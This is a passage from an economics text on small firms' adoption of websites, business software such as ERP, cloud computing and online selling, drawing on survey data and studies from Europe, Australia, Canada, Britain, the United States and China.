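On simple averages, both uses were more common in big cities. Enhancement was one and a half times as common in metropolitan areas of more than a million people as in those with fewer than 250,000. Participation was 10 to 15% less likely in small metropolitan and rural areas than in the largest cities. But big cities contain more banks, media companies and telecommunications firms, which use a lot of computing wherever they are. A fair test therefore has to compare establishments of the same size in the same industry. This roughly estimates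 how an establishment's internet use would change if it moved from Chicago to Peoria.

*City or Country* (2004), a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that, with industry and size held constant, participation was 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points less common in medium and large metropolitan areas than in rural ones, while enhancement was 0.8 to 1.1 points more common. Each theory was right about one kind of use, though neither effect was large. Before the adjustment, the enhancement rate in large metropolitan areas was nearly 40% higher than in rural areas. After it, the advantage of about one point was only 6 to 9% of the average rate of 12.6%. The mix of industries explained most of the unadjusted gap.

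Australian figures for 2006, which mostly describe very small firms, show a similar pattern. Internet use was almost the same in the state capitals (82%) as elsewhere (80%), but 33% of firms in the capitals had a web presence, compared with 23% elsewhere. The Bureau did not adjust these rates for industry, so some of the gap in web presence may also come from the kinds of business found in cities.

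Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2005) asked in *Technology Adoption In and Out of Major Urban Areas* whether a firm's own resources could replace what a city offers. They studied internet technology for communication inside an establishment because they expected its benefits to be much the same anywhere, so any effect of location would reflect costs. They measured resources by the firm's experience with other computing projects, at the same site or at its other sites.

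Such experience raised adoption everywhere, but more so outside large cities. A remote establishment with strong capabilities of its own (one standard deviation above the average) was more likely to adopt than a city establishment with weak ones. Experience at a firm's other sites also had a larger effect in remote places, though it usually did not offset the disadvantage of the location. Small companies with a single site in an isolated place were the least likely to adopt.

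"Small" in that result still means more than 100 employees, because the sample contains nothing smaller. Forman and colleagues acknowledge that their participation rate is probably too high for American business as a whole, and they cite earlier evidence that very small establishments rarely invest in enhancement. These data therefore don't show whether the 2005 finding applies to a shop with five workers. It may well apply, because such a shop has no programmer or sister site and depends entirely on the help it can find nearby. But the shop might equally ignore the advanced uses and buy something simple that needs no local expert.

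### "Not suited to the nature of the business"

For years, owners without a website gave much the same reason, that it didn't suit their business or they didn't need one. In the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business Use of Information Technology, 2000-01*, 48% of businesses without a web presence said the main reason was that the technology was not suited to the nature of their business. In the 2011-12 edition, firms that were online but had no web presence chose reasons from a list, and 64% chose "no need for a web presence". Far fewer chose a lack of technical expertise (23%), a lack of customer demand (20%) or the cost of setting one up (18%). The OECD working paper *ICT, E-Business and Small and Medium Enterprises* also lists "lack of applicability" among the principal reasons for non-adoption, along with little incentive to change when the returns are unclear.

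These answers could fit either the threshold model, in which owners considered a website and correctly decided that it would not be profitable, or the contact model, in which they did not know what a website could do for them. Owners in either position would tick the same box, so surveys of reasons alone cannot show which model applies.

In Australia in 2006, 92% of businesses in health and community services used the internet, but only 15% had a web presence. Among hotels, cafes and restaurants, only 67% used the internet, but 34% had a web presence. If unfamiliarity with the technology had been keeping firms off the web, a web presence should have been more common among the health businesses. A plausible explanation is that a clinic with a full appointment book has little use for enquiries from strangers, while a hotel depends on them. In construction, where firms often find work through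 builders they already know, 80% used the internet and 13% had a web presence.

Owners' view that a technology was "not suited" to their business held up much better for websites than for internet access. In 2001, 31% of Australian businesses had no internet access, and 44% of those gave unsuitability as their main reason, so about 14% of all businesses were offline mainly for that reason. Ten years later only 9% were offline for any reason, so some of those firms, or the firms that replaced them, must have come to see the internet differently. By the same calculation, 37% of all businesses in 2001 had no website mainly because they thought one unsuitable, and 49% still had no web presence in 2017.

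Even the firms that first went without an internet connection and later got one were not necessarily wrong to wait, since a connection in 2001 was slower and reached fewer customers than one in 2011. In *No, Australian Small business AREN'T flunking out online* (2015), a journalist at The Register defended businesses that still had no website on similar grounds, calling them pragmatists. The journalist also complained that companies selling online services like to quote low adoption rates.

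Some evidence points the other way. The Bureau's *Selected Characteristics of Australian Business, 2011-12* reports that 64% of businesses that had introduced or were working on some innovation in 2011–12 had a web presence, compared with 28% of the rest. Curious owners may find uses for a website that others overlook, but the gap could also just reflect size, because larger firms innovate more and are more likely to have a website. Nearly a quarter of the firms without a web presence also said they lacked the expertise, which is not a judgement about what a website is worth.

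"Not applicable" seems to have been a sound answer at the time for many local firms with steady customers. But the benefit of a website was growing, so an owner who decided against one in 2001 and never reconsidered could have been right then but wrong by 2010. Cheaper websites would not have changed many minds, since few of the firms without one gave cost as the reason.

### Did the firms without websites lose anything?

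If a website would have been worth its cost for most small firms, those without one should have been falling behind. Two studies are relevant, one from Canada and one comparing small and medium-sized firms with and without websites.

The Canadian work came from the Canadian e-Business Initiative, a business-led partnership. The federal department Industry Canada supported the data collection, as did Cisco and Telus, which sell internet equipment or services. The initiative's report *Net Impact Canada IV* (2005) warned that adoption of "Internet Business Solutions" had stalled, with half of small and medium-sized firms still using none. The term covered everything from email and websites to online selling and purchasing systems.

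The evidence that adoption stalled is weak. The 2002 survey covered firms with 50 to 500 employees in five broad sectors, and 50% said they used "Internet Business Solutions". The 2004 survey found a rate of 42% among firms of the same size, but it covered only retail, wholesale and manufacturing, which the researchers had picked because they were behind. One would expect a lower rate in those sectors even if adoption was rising everywhere. Both rates also depend on whether managers thought the term applied to their company, and a manager whose company had email and a simple website might well have said no.

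*Net Impact Study Canada* (2003) reports that a further 20% of firms in the earlier survey intended to adopt within three years. Nobody followed up with the same firms to see whether they did, so these intentions have the same weakness as those in the EDI surveys.

*Net Impact Canada IV* also gives the average changes that adopters reported: revenue rose by 8.5%, the cost of goods sold fell by 1.8%, and overheads fell by 2.6%. The report applies these averages to a hypothetical firm with revenue of $10 million, and its profit rises from $1 million to $2.02 million. If that is right, half of Canada's smaller firms were missing out on large gains, and *Net Impact Canada IV* asks why adoption had stalled when the rewards were so great.

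The imaginary firm's profit rises so much partly because the calculation has it selling 8.5% more while spending less in total on the goods it sells, $7.86 million instead of $8 million. A firm that sells more normally has to buy more goods. If the cost of goods rises in line with sales before the 1.8% saving is applied, it reaches $8.52 million, and the profit is about $1.35 million. That is still a large gain, but the people who reported it had chosen to adopt and were estimating the effect of their own decision. Firms that expected to gain most would have adopted first, so their average gain is a poor guide to what a hairdresser would gain.

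The report partly concedes this. When the researchers asked 500 non-adopters in 2004 for their reasons, they mainly cited an uncertain business case, and few mentioned cost or a lack of skills. The report accepts that some service businesses with local customers, such as hairdressers and car washes, may never have a business case. But firms that were uncertain of the business case may still have had one. In the Initiative's discussions with 56 owners and managers, some had never found the time to look into the benefits, and others had been let down by the people they hired. One went to a friend, who built a good website in two weeks but then did a terrible job of the online shop. These owners needed time and money even to find out whether the technology would pay, an information problem that a leaflet promoting the internet would not have solved.

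*Websites and SMEs* (Masurel, 2004) compared firms' results instead of their opinions. Firms with websites were more than twice as large as those without, but the two groups grew at about the same pace. This suggests that firms without websites were not making a serious mistake. It is roughly what the threshold model predicts if those firms had little to gain from a website, although some firms with websites may have grown more slowly without them.

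Among firms with websites, early adopters performed better than late ones. Masurel attributes this to the early adopters having overcome their initial problems, which would mean that a website improves performance only after a few years of work on it. But well-run firms may have been quicker to try the web and would have performed better anyway. Distinguishing between these explanations would have required giving websites to randomly chosen firms and comparing them with firms without websites several years later.

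## Business software, from installed systems to cloud subscriptions

A small firm could put up a website without changing how it worked. Business software changes more of the working day because staff have to enter orders, payments and stock as they go. If many of those entries are wrong, the firm is worse off than it would be without the software.

Accounting software records what a firm earns, spends and owes, and produces its invoices and accounts. Customer relationship management (CRM) software keeps each customer's details, enquiries and purchases in one place, so whoever answers the phone can see what a colleague promised last week. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software runs sales, purchasing, stock, production and accounts from a single set of records. When a salesperson enters an order, an ERP system can reserve the parts, reorder any that are running low, schedule the job and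 prepare the invoice. European statistics also cover business intelligence software, which firms use to analyse their data.

### Installing ERP in a firm of 20

A joinery firm with 20 workers that decides to install ERP has to start with its data. The office, the workshop and the bookkeeper may each keep their own customer list, and the same hinge may appear under three names. Someone must merge the lists, give every part one code and count the stock. If the count is wrong, the system will order hinges the firm already has, or the office will promise kitchens that the workshop can't build.

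The firm then has to change its procedures. At present, a joiner who needs a box of hinges takes one, and the storekeeper orders more when the shelf looks empty. With ERP, the joiner has to record every box. The owner, who sets prices from memory and gives long-standing customers a discount, has to write down the rules or approve each exception on a screen. Nobody has written most of these rules down, so the staff first have to agree on what they are, and some people will lose a freedom they liked.

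Then everyone needs training, and the firm has to switch to the new system. For some weeks people work slowly, make mistakes and keep updating the old paper records in case the new ones are wrong.

Suppose a firm spends 500 hours on data and settings, trains each of its 20 workers for 15 hours, and has everyone working 15% slower for two months. If a worker's year is 1,600 hours, co-invention takes 500 + 300 + 800 = 1,600 hours, or one worker's full year, on top of what the firm pays for software.

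Real firms describe similar trouble. Stratton, Whelan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding technology adoption among UK SMEs*, interviewed decision-makers at 30 British firms with fewer than 250 employees. Those who had difficult installations cited moving old data, connecting new software to existing systems, and winning over reluctant staff. Some firms took three or four years to get from noticing a need to choosing a product. One 30-employee business in the farming, forestry and fishing sector wanted a simple CRM system connected to its website and marketing emails. It then found that the CRM system was incompatible with its existing accounting software, so it had to replace the accounting software too.

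### Two decades of European figures

In early 2005, European statisticians asked firms whether their computer system for managing orders was automatically linked to at least one other internal system for reordering supplies, invoicing and payment, or running production, logistics or services. Linking systems in this way is close to what ERP does. Reis reports that 31% of small firms, 49% of medium ones and 68% of large ones had such a link. Fewer firms, 14% of small ones and 34% of large ones, had linked their order systems to those of customers or suppliers.

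Some of the national figures are odd. Sweden led Europe in small-firm websites, yet only 21% of its small firms reported an internal link, compared with 48% in Greece. The British figure was 6%. Managers in different countries may have understood the question differently, so the EU averages are probably more useful than the national rankings.

Twenty years later, the survey's questions named types of software. According to *Larger enterprises used more e-business apps in 2025*, a release from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, 53% of firms with at least ten workers used ERP, CRM or business intelligence software. The table adds ratios and odds ratios to the published rates.

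| Technology | Small firms | Large firms | Gap in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order system linked internally, 2005 | 31% | 68% | 37 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| ERP, 2025 | 41% | 89% | 48 | 2.2 | 11.6 |
| CRM, 2025 | 25% | 65% | 41 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| Business intelligence, 2025 | 11% | 69% | 58 | 6.3 | 18.0 |

(The gap for CRM is 41 points because Eurostat calculated it before rounding.)

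The first two rows do not form a proper trend, because linking orders to invoices in 2005 did not require an ERP package and the countries in the average have changed. Still, small firms were much less likely to use ERP in 2025 than large firms were to have linked their order systems in 2005. On this loose comparison, small firms are more than 20 years behind large ones and show no sign of catching up.

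The gap is widest for business intelligence software because it is useful only to a firm that already has a lot of clean data and someone with the time to study it. An owner with 40 customers probably knows which of them are profitable without using the software.

Adoption also varies by country. In Denmark and Finland, 73% of firms used at least one of the three types in 2025, compared with 31% in Bulgaria. Small firms in Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands were the most likely to have internal links in 2005, at 55 to 58%, and all three countries were still near the top for business software in 2025.

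### The software that did reach micro-firms

Several British surveys also cover micro-firms. Stratton and colleagues' report uses an online survey of 2,000 firms in late 2024 and a telephone survey of 1,001 in early 2025. Both surveys exclude owners who work alone, and their results are weighted to match the national mix of firm sizes, so they mainly describe micro-firms.

Accounting software was common and ERP was rare in both surveys. In the online survey, 47% of firms used accounting software, 22% used CRM and 6% used ERP. In the telephone survey, 72% used accounting software and 4% used ERP. It is strange that accounting software was much more common in the telephone survey, because fewer of its firms used any digital technology at all (79%, compared with 94% online). The surveys differed in how they recruited firms and worded the question.

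*Investigating Disparities in SMEs Digitalisation* (Mahmood, Asghar and Kousha, 2024) found the same order in the British government's Longitudinal Small Business Survey, a telephone survey of roughly 10,000 businesses. Between 2018 and 2022, use of accounting software stayed above 80%, while use of ERP rose from 6.7% to 10.9%. These percentages come from only about 2,000 answers a year. If the firms that answered used more software than the rest, both rates are too high.

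Accounting software probably spread so much further mainly because firms in the same country keep their accounts by much the same rules, so one product suits nearly all of them, as with email. Stock, pricing and production differ far more from one firm to the next. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that small firms find accounting software more practical and essential. That is surely part of the reason, but a shop's customers and stock are essential too.

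Accounting software also requires fewer people to change their habits, perhaps two in a firm of 20. A CRM system is of little use unless everyone who deals with customers records their conversations, and in the joinery firm even the person fetching hinges has to use the ERP system.

Many firms also already pay an expert who knows the software. In Stratton and colleagues' interviews, accountants often recommended financial software and then helped clients to use it. The telephone survey asked about each firm's latest technology of any kind, and 13% had gone to an accountant for information about it and 9% had bought it through one. An accountant with 80 clients who spends 40 hours learning a program has spent half an hour per client. Most small firms have no comparable adviser who visits every year to discuss how they store their stock.

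Even accounting software can be a poor fit. An eight-person electricity supply business chose a package because similar firms recommended it, but the owners disliked it and switched to another. They blamed themselves for forgetting that "every business is different".

Many owners believe their own firm is unusual, which discourages them from buying standard products. The manager of a 60-person manufacturer said that the firm had many special cases and wanted technology to fit its needs, rather than the other way round. Stratton and colleagues accept that some firms do need made-to-measure software, but suspect that others ask for it because they don't know what standard products can do. A firm that really is unusual faces high adaptation costs, but one that only believes it is unusual lacks information, which a conversation with a similar firm might be enough to provide.

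Evidence from micro-firms supports both explanations. Roper and Bourke (2018), in *Industry 4.0 is coming*, surveyed about 9,500 of them in Britain, Ireland and the United States about seven technologies, including CRM, web-based accounting and cloud computing. Firms with more business contacts were more likely to adopt, as the contact model predicts. Firms with a business plan, staff training or outside finance were also more likely to adopt, which fits the threshold model because such firms can probably get more out of the software. Ambition to grow was associated with adoption too. But Roper and Bourke surveyed the firms only once, and a firm may well write a plan, train its staff and buy software all for the same reason, such as a large new contract.

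In the online survey of British firms, only 12% of technology users said that putting their technology in place had been difficult, and 53% called it easy. These answers are weak evidence about ERP, though, because so few of the firms had tried it. In the telephone survey, the share of firms that named ERP as their latest technology rounds to 0%.

### Reorganised work and the productivity J-curve

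If installation takes this much work, firms need a good return to justify it. Economists who studied the returns in the 1990s and 2000s found that firms with similar computers got very different results, and that much depended on how each firm organised its work.

In 2002, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt published a study of large American companies, *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*. They found that computers added more to output in companies that also gave teams more say over their own work and employed more skilled people.

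In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen tested the role of management by comparing workplaces in Britain with owners of different nationalities. American-owned workplaces got more output from their computers than those owned by other foreign multinationals, although all of them operated under the same laws and in the same markets. Bloom and colleagues traced the advantage to how American companies hired, promoted and rewarded people.

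Jin and McElheran (2024) point out in *Economies Before Scale* that studies of returns to computing have relied mainly on large, established companies. Reorganising may cost a firm with 20 workers less because it has no layers of management to remove, but it also has nobody whose job is to plan the change.

Reorganisation also takes time, during which a firm can look less productive than before. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after a line that dips and then climbs above its starting point.

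The joinery firm's 20 workers put in 32,000 hours a year and produce €1.6 million of output, after subtracting the cost of materials, or €50 an hour. In the year of the installation, 1,600 of those hours are spent on data, training and mistakes. Output falls by 5% to €1.52 million, and output per hour falls to €47.50. If the system saves enough time from the second year for the same staff to produce 4% more than before the installation, output per hour rises to €52.

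Part of the dip is a measurement error. In the first year the staff also produced clean records, written procedures and new skills. These are assets, just as a machine is, but accountants and statisticians don't count them as output, so measured productivity is too low while the firm is building them. Later it is too high, because the firm is using assets that were never counted.

The joinery firm still has to get through the initial dip, losing €80,000 of output in the first year before gaining €64,000 a year, less the cost of the software. A large company can cover such a loss from other business, while a small one may have to borrow or let customers down. The owner cannot tell from the first year's results whether the gains will follow, because a failed installation produces the same dip.

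### Renting software and computing power

From the late 2000s, firms could increasingly rent computing over the internet. In cloud computing, a supplier runs the machines and software, and the customer pays by subscription or by usage. A firm that once had to buy a server and pay someone to maintain it can now pay a monthly fee and cancel if the software doesn't suit it. If the large upfront payment was the main obstacle for small firms, the cloud should have narrowed the gap between them and large firms.

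In *Cloud Computing Is Helping Smaller, Newer Firms Compete* (2018), Nicholas Bloom and Nicola Pierri examined the adoption of cloud computing across American businesses and argued that technology can give small and new firms an advantage. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, promoted the research as evidence of a "democratizing force". DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis summarize the finding in *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (2025), saying that young and small firms were adopting the cloud faster than they had adopted earlier technologies. This comparison with the past does not mean that small firms had caught up with large ones, or that the cloud made them more productive.

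Jin and McElheran looked for effects on performance in American census data on more than 26,000 manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014. They compared the value of the computer equipment each plant owned with its yearly spending on outside computer services. Among plants up to five years old, those that spent twice as much on outside services sold about 0.5% more with the same labour, materials and equipment. Older plants showed no such gain on average.

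Young plants that spent more on outside services were somewhat less likely to close, though this result is only weakly significant. Owning more computer equipment went with a higher risk of closing among young plants but a lower risk among older ones.

Jin and McElheran argue that the advantage of renting comes from uncertainty. A new business doesn't know what it will need in two years, and it can't get its money back from a server it no longer wants. Their tests support this. The gains from renting were larger in industries with unpredictable demand. They also appeared in new plants that established companies had opened in unfamiliar industries, although those plants were not short of money. Jin and McElheran found no larger gains among businesses likely to have trouble borrowing. In the threshold model, renting removes one reason to wait because the cost is no longer sunk.

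This evidence has two weaknesses as a test of the cloud's effect on small firms. The census category covers all kinds of purchased computer services, including advice and training, so Jin and McElheran cannot isolate the cloud's effect. They can show only that the gains for young plants appeared after 2009, about when suppliers began to offer cloud services suitable for businesses. The young plants were also not necessarily small. They had 69 workers on average, and 70% of them belonged to companies with more than one site. When Jin and McElheran separated size from age, older plants, small or large, gained mainly from equipment they owned.

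DeStefano and colleagues had data on cloud use itself, for 8,251 British firms in 2008, 2013 and 2015. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading, since a firm may sign up for cloud services because it is already growing. They therefore used the spread of fast fibre broadband, which made cloud services much more practical.

Between 2009 and 2014, engineers upgraded about 30% of Britain's telephone exchanges for fibre. A firm's connection speed then depended on its distance from the exchange, and beyond about a kilometre, fibre was little better than the older broadband. So two similar firms, one 300 metres from an upgraded exchange and the other two kilometres away, had very different access to the cloud. Neither had chosen its address to get faster broadband. Some exchange sites date from the 19th century, and DeStefano and colleagues excluded firms that had started after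 2008 or moved. They also checked that firms near upgraded exchanges had not been growing faster before the upgrade.

Among firms that were at most ten years old in 2008, using the cloud raised employment by an estimated 14.3% a year and sales by 15.9% a year. Older firms had no detectable gain in either, although their sales per worker rose.

The figure for young firms is large, since growth of 14.3% a year turns 20 workers into 51 over seven years. It is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about 5% to 25% a year. A simple comparison of users and non-users, without the fibre method, gives about 5%. DeStefano and colleagues explain that their method measures the effect on firms that adopted the cloud because fibre arrived, and that these firms may have had more to gain than most. It is safer to conclude that the cloud helped young firms grow than to rely on any particular rate.

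Young firms were slower to adopt the cloud, even though it may have been most valuable to them. Averaged over 2013 and 2015, about 25% of young firms used it, compared with 35% of older firms.

It is less clear whether cloud computing helps small firms in particular. *Scaling Up to the Cloud* (2024) notes that most studies have compared young firms with old ones, and few have examined whether smaller firms gain more. DeStefano and colleagues report that youth and small size both mattered for some outcomes, with the strongest results among firms that were both young and small. But their data contain no micro-firms.

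### Cheaper computing, unequal ERP

ERP suppliers also moved to the cloud, but in 2025 large EU firms were still more than twice as likely as small ones to use ERP. A likely reason is that renting software removes the cost of equipment but not the cost of adaptation.

Cloud subscriptions make simple software much easier to adopt but complicated software only a little easier, because they remove the initial cost of buying a system but not the cost of adapting to it. In the joinery firm, the 1,600 hours of adaptation cost €80,000 in lost output. If a server and licences would have cost another €30,000, moving to the cloud cuts the initial cost by 27%, from €110,000 to €80,000, and adds a monthly fee. Suppose accounting software would have cost €2,000 to buy and takes 20 hours to set up, worth €1,000. Renting it cuts the initial cost by two-thirds, from €3,000 to €1,000.

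British firms' use of the cloud fits this account. In DeStefano and colleagues' data for 2013 and 2015, about 21% of firms stored files there and 17% used it for email, both of which work in much the same way everywhere. Only 10% used it for CRM and 7% for finance or accounting software. The arrival of fibre brought many firms to the cloud, but DeStefano and colleagues found hardly any sign that it had increased the use of ERP and CRM of any kind, rented or installed. Their test was meant to confirm that fibre affected firms through the cloud and not through other technologies, and it covers only the years to 2015.

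Firms can rent computing power instead of buying it, but they still take time to learn to use even this simple technology well. *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* tracks how efficiently nearly 100,000 firms used the processing power they rented. Their efficiency rose by 33% in the first year and levelled off only after four years.

The benefits of ERP also depend on size. Its main purpose is to keep people informed about each other's work, a task that grows much faster than the number of people. Five workers form 10 pairs who might need to update each other, 20 workers form 190, and 200 workers form 19,900. In a workshop of five, people can settle most questions by talking, and the owner may be right to refuse ERP at any price. Firms with 20 or 30 workers probably have more to gain from cheaper adaptation, because they have too much to keep track of from memory but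 can't spare anyone for a year.

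## Selling online, from own web shops to marketplaces

A website that only describes a business can stay unchanged for years, but once it takes orders, someone has to keep it accurate every day and fill orders from strangers. Online selling, or e-commerce, therefore requires some of the same discipline as business software, and it adds several jobs that a small shop may never have done before.

### What an online order involves

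Suppose a shop sells its last teapot at the counter, and five minutes later someone orders the same teapot from the website. Unless the till and the website share a stock record, the order will go through even though the shop has none left.

The shop also needs a company to process card payments, and the shop usually bears the loss if a buyer uses a stolen card. Somebody has to pack each teapot so that it doesn't break in the post. In the EU, buyers can return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so the shop has to inspect returned goods, refund the buyers and correct the stock record again.

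Selling online also pushes prices down, because customers can compare the shop with every other seller in the country. Say the teapot costs the shop €24 and sells for €40 at the counter. A distant rival sells it online for €36, so the shop matches that price and keeps €3 after paying €9 for postage, packing and card fees. If one order in ten is returned, and the shop loses the €9 plus €6 for return postage, ten orders earn it €12 in total, less than the €16 it makes on one counter sale. A potter whose teapots nobody else makes can still charge €40 online, and keeps €7 on each one that isn't returned.

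Buying online requires almost none of this work. Reis reports that in the European survey of early 2005, 22% of small firms had placed orders over computer networks in the previous year, but only 10% had received any. He suggests that selling is harder because it can require a new business model.

The work of selling online also depends on the trade. Almost a third of hotels and similar businesses took orders online, compared with 3% of construction firms. A hotel has nothing to deliver or take back, and its stock is the rooms available on each date, while a builder usually has to inspect a job before quoting a price.

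### Slow growth in Europe

Eurostat's *E-commerce statistics* (2024) gives the rates by firm size for 2022. The table compares them with the rates for 2004, the year the 2005 survey covered, and adds three measures of the size gap. Both surveys count orders received by EDI as well as through websites.

| Firms that took orders online | Small | Medium | Large | Gap between small and large, in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
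|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 10% | 18% | 31% | 21 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 2022 | 21% | 30% | 46% | 25 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The share of small firms selling online roughly doubled in 18 years. Small firms fell further behind large firms in percentage points but gained on the other two measures. They did better than they had with ERP, though their 2022 rate was still well below large firms' 2004 rate. The countries in the two averages differ, so small changes in the gap mean little.

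This is very slow. If the ceiling is 100%, the figures for small firms imply a speed, b, of about 0.05 in Griliches's formula, and a rise from 12% to 88% would take more than 80 years. More plausibly, the ceiling is far below 100% and has been rising slowly, as it did for Australian websites. Many small firms, such as builders and repairers, sell little that a stranger could order online.

Some of large firms' lead in electronic orders comes from EDI. In 2022, large firms received 22.9% of their turnover through electronic orders, compared with 8.1% for small firms. About two-thirds of the large firms' share came through EDI-type messages, leaving 7.7% of turnover from websites and apps. The web figure for firms of all sizes was 6.7%, so the figure for small and medium firms combined must have been lower than 6.7%. Large firms therefore led in web orders too, but by less than in electronic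 orders overall.

Newer figures cover firms of all sizes together. Trading Economics' *Enterprises having received orders online (at least 1%)*, which republishes Eurostat data, tracks the share of firms that get at least 1% of their turnover from online orders. That share rose from a low of 12.8% in the 2011 survey to 20.75% in 2024, then slipped to 20.25% in 2025.

Ireland has more recent figures by firm size. According to *E-Commerce Sales*, from the Central Statistics Office (CSO), 33% of small firms had internet sales in 2023. The figure was 37.9% in 2024, according to the CSO's *E-Commerce*, and 34.9% in its release for 2025, compared with about 53.5% for large firms that year. The gap between small and large firms is thus much narrower in Ireland than it was across Europe on average in 2022. But the rate for small Irish firms moves by several points from year to year, which probably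 reflects the sample as much as any real change.

### Renting a place in someone else's shop

A small firm that wanted to sell online in the late 1990s often had to pay someone to build the shop. Marketplaces offered another way. eBay opened in 1995, Amazon let outside sellers onto its site in 2000, the Chinese company Alibaba launched Taobao in 2003, and Etsy, for craft goods, followed in 2005. A marketplace supplies the pages, search box, payment system and shoppers, while the seller supplies photographs, descriptions and goods. Some also store and ship the goods for a fee.

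Hosted shop services such as Shopify, which opened in 2006, take over less of the seller's work. For a monthly fee, the service runs the software and the checkout. The seller keeps its own name, web address and customer list, but has to find its own customers.

Marketplaces replace much of the fixed cost of running a web shop with a fee that rises with sales. If, for example, a firm's own web shop costs €3,000 a year to run and a marketplace takes 15% of each sale, the marketplace is cheaper until sales reach €20,000 a year. It therefore suits a firm that sells little or doesn't yet know whether it will sell anything. Marketplaces should thus have helped small firms more than large ones.

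In the 2005 survey, 6% of Lithuanian firms sold online, compared with 32% in Denmark, then the highest rate in the EU. By 2022 Lithuania had the highest rate, at 38.9%, while Denmark was at 36.7%. According to Eurostat, 82% of Lithuanian firms with web sales used a marketplace and 43% used their own website or app, compared with 23% and 96% in Denmark. Lithuanian firms seem to have skipped building their own shops. The comparison can't prove that marketplaces caused the rise, since much else changed in Lithuania in those years, but the same growth seems unlikely if every firm had needed its own shop.

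Across the EU, 43% of firms with web sales used a marketplace in 2022 and 85% used their own sites, so about 15% relied on marketplaces alone. Marketplace sales made up 0.9% of all firms' turnover, compared with 5.8% for sales through firms' own sites. Cross-Border Magazine's *Marketplace Usage Across the EU* gives 1.3% and 7.1% for 2024, again from Eurostat data. These shares are a poor guide to what a marketplace is worth to a firm with 12 employees, because they are weighted by turnover and a few airlines and large retailers with busy sites count for more than thousands of craft sellers.

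### What dependence costs

The most visible cost of a marketplace is the percentage it takes from each sale. Sellers must also share data and depend on algorithms they can neither inspect nor control, according to Muhammad, Dey and colleagues in *Digital transformation or digital divide*. A shop may also lose control of its customer data, and if it leaves the marketplace, its reviews normally stay behind. Amazon also competes with the sellers on its marketplace by offering its own goods next to theirs.

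Yizhou Jin and Zhengyun Sun worked with a leading Chinese platform on *Lifting Growth Barriers for New Firms* (2021), which reports that registration is free and most sellers pay no commission. But an inexperienced seller can take more than half an hour to list one product the way the platform requires. Sellers who don't put down a deposit, which can be as much as 5,000 yuan (about $700), appear much lower in the search results. The platform removes shops that have nothing listed for four weeks.

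Being seen costs more, because most shoppers search for a product rather than a shop, and over 90% of them use a phone, where few results fit on the screen. Sellers bid for the best positions and pay each time a shopper clicks. Jin and Sun (2025), in *Entry and Advertising on Digital Platforms*, put advertising at about 80% of the platform's revenue. The platform keeps its ranking method secret, even from many of its own employees, to keep sellers from manipulating the results. A seller therefore can't easily tell whether a bad month came from its prices, its photographs or a change in the ranking method.

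Small firms no longer need to do most of the technical work that once kept them out of e-commerce, but they face intense competition for attention. Of every 10,000 sellers who registered on the platform in 2019, 5,069 had at least one visitor in the following year and 1,525 earned any revenue. Only 62 ranked in the top tenth of all sellers by revenue in their first month, and 43 did in their twelfth. Jin and Sun suggest that a seller needed only about 1,000 yuan (roughly $145) of sales a month to reach the top tenth.

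Many of the 10,000 were probably never serious about selling, since signing up was free and more than a third of the new sellers in Jin and Sun's earlier study never listed a product. But the odds had also worsened since 2017, when 2,953 of every 10,000 newcomers earned some revenue, nearly twice as many as in 2019.

### Connecting villages in China

Because firms choose for themselves whether to sell online, two teams of economists assigned help with it at random.

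Couture, Faber and colleagues (2021), in *Connecting the Countryside via E-Commerce*, ran a randomised trial within the first nationwide programme to bring e-commerce to rural China. A large e-commerce company set up delivery to and from villages that had little or none, and put a terminal in the middle of each village, with a manager who helped people buy and sell online. The researchers randomly chose 60 of 100 candidate villages to join the programme, kept the other 40 for comparison, and surveyed households before the programme and about a year later.

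Couture and colleagues found little evidence that rural producers or workers earned more, although the hope was that farmers and workshops would reach customers in the cities. The gains went to shoppers, through a lower cost of living. Only a minority of households benefited, and they tended to be younger, richer and in more remote places.

These gains came mainly from solving the delivery problem, and extra efforts to adapt e-commerce to rural people added little. Delivery was enough for a household that wanted a cheaper washing machine, but a farmer selling peaches also needed packaging, a steady supply, good photographs and a way to stand out from other sellers. A year is a short time to build all that, so the trial doesn't rule out later gains for producers. But it is evidence against the idea that connecting people to a large market is enough to turn them into sellers.

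### Training new sellers

If know-how is what sellers lack, teaching it should help. Jin and Sun tested this in one of the largest experiments on small business. From May 2019, the platform gave a random share of its new sellers access to free online training in its seller app, and by June 2020 more than two million had received it.

The training consisted of short tasks matched to each seller's results. A shop with few visitors, for example, might get a task on attracting more, with a tutorial, a forum for questions and a target to reach. Other tasks covered listing products, choosing search words for advertisements and answering customers faster. In a survey of 566 sellers, most of whom had used the training, about 72% had one or two employees and 74% had less than a year's experience of e-commerce.

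Jin and Sun followed 712,118 sellers who registered between May and August 2019, each for nine months. The 177,026 sellers with access to the training earned 1.7% more revenue than those without, though only about a quarter of those with access tried a task. If access made no difference to the rest, the training raised its users' revenue by 6.6%.

The gain was worth little money. Over nine months it came to $1.8 million in revenue for all the sellers with access, or about $10 each, and the effect was clear only from the second month to the fourth. The effect on profit is unknown, because trained sellers advertised more and Jin and Sun could not see what they spent.

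The percentages are somewhat unreliable too. Most sellers had no revenue in most months, and since zero has no logarithm, Jin and Sun added one to every figure before taking logs, which makes the result depend partly on the unit of currency. When they used plain revenue instead, the effect disappeared because a few very successful sellers had so much influence on the estimate. The training probably helped slightly, mostly by bringing in more visitors.

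The training did not change what sellers offered, what they charged or whether they listed anything. Jin and Sun point out that a seller still needs a source of goods and money, which no tutorial can provide. Men and women gained about equally, as did sellers who had listed products on their first day and those who hadn't. But sellers in less developed regions used the training less and got less from it, so it favored sellers in places that were already ahead.

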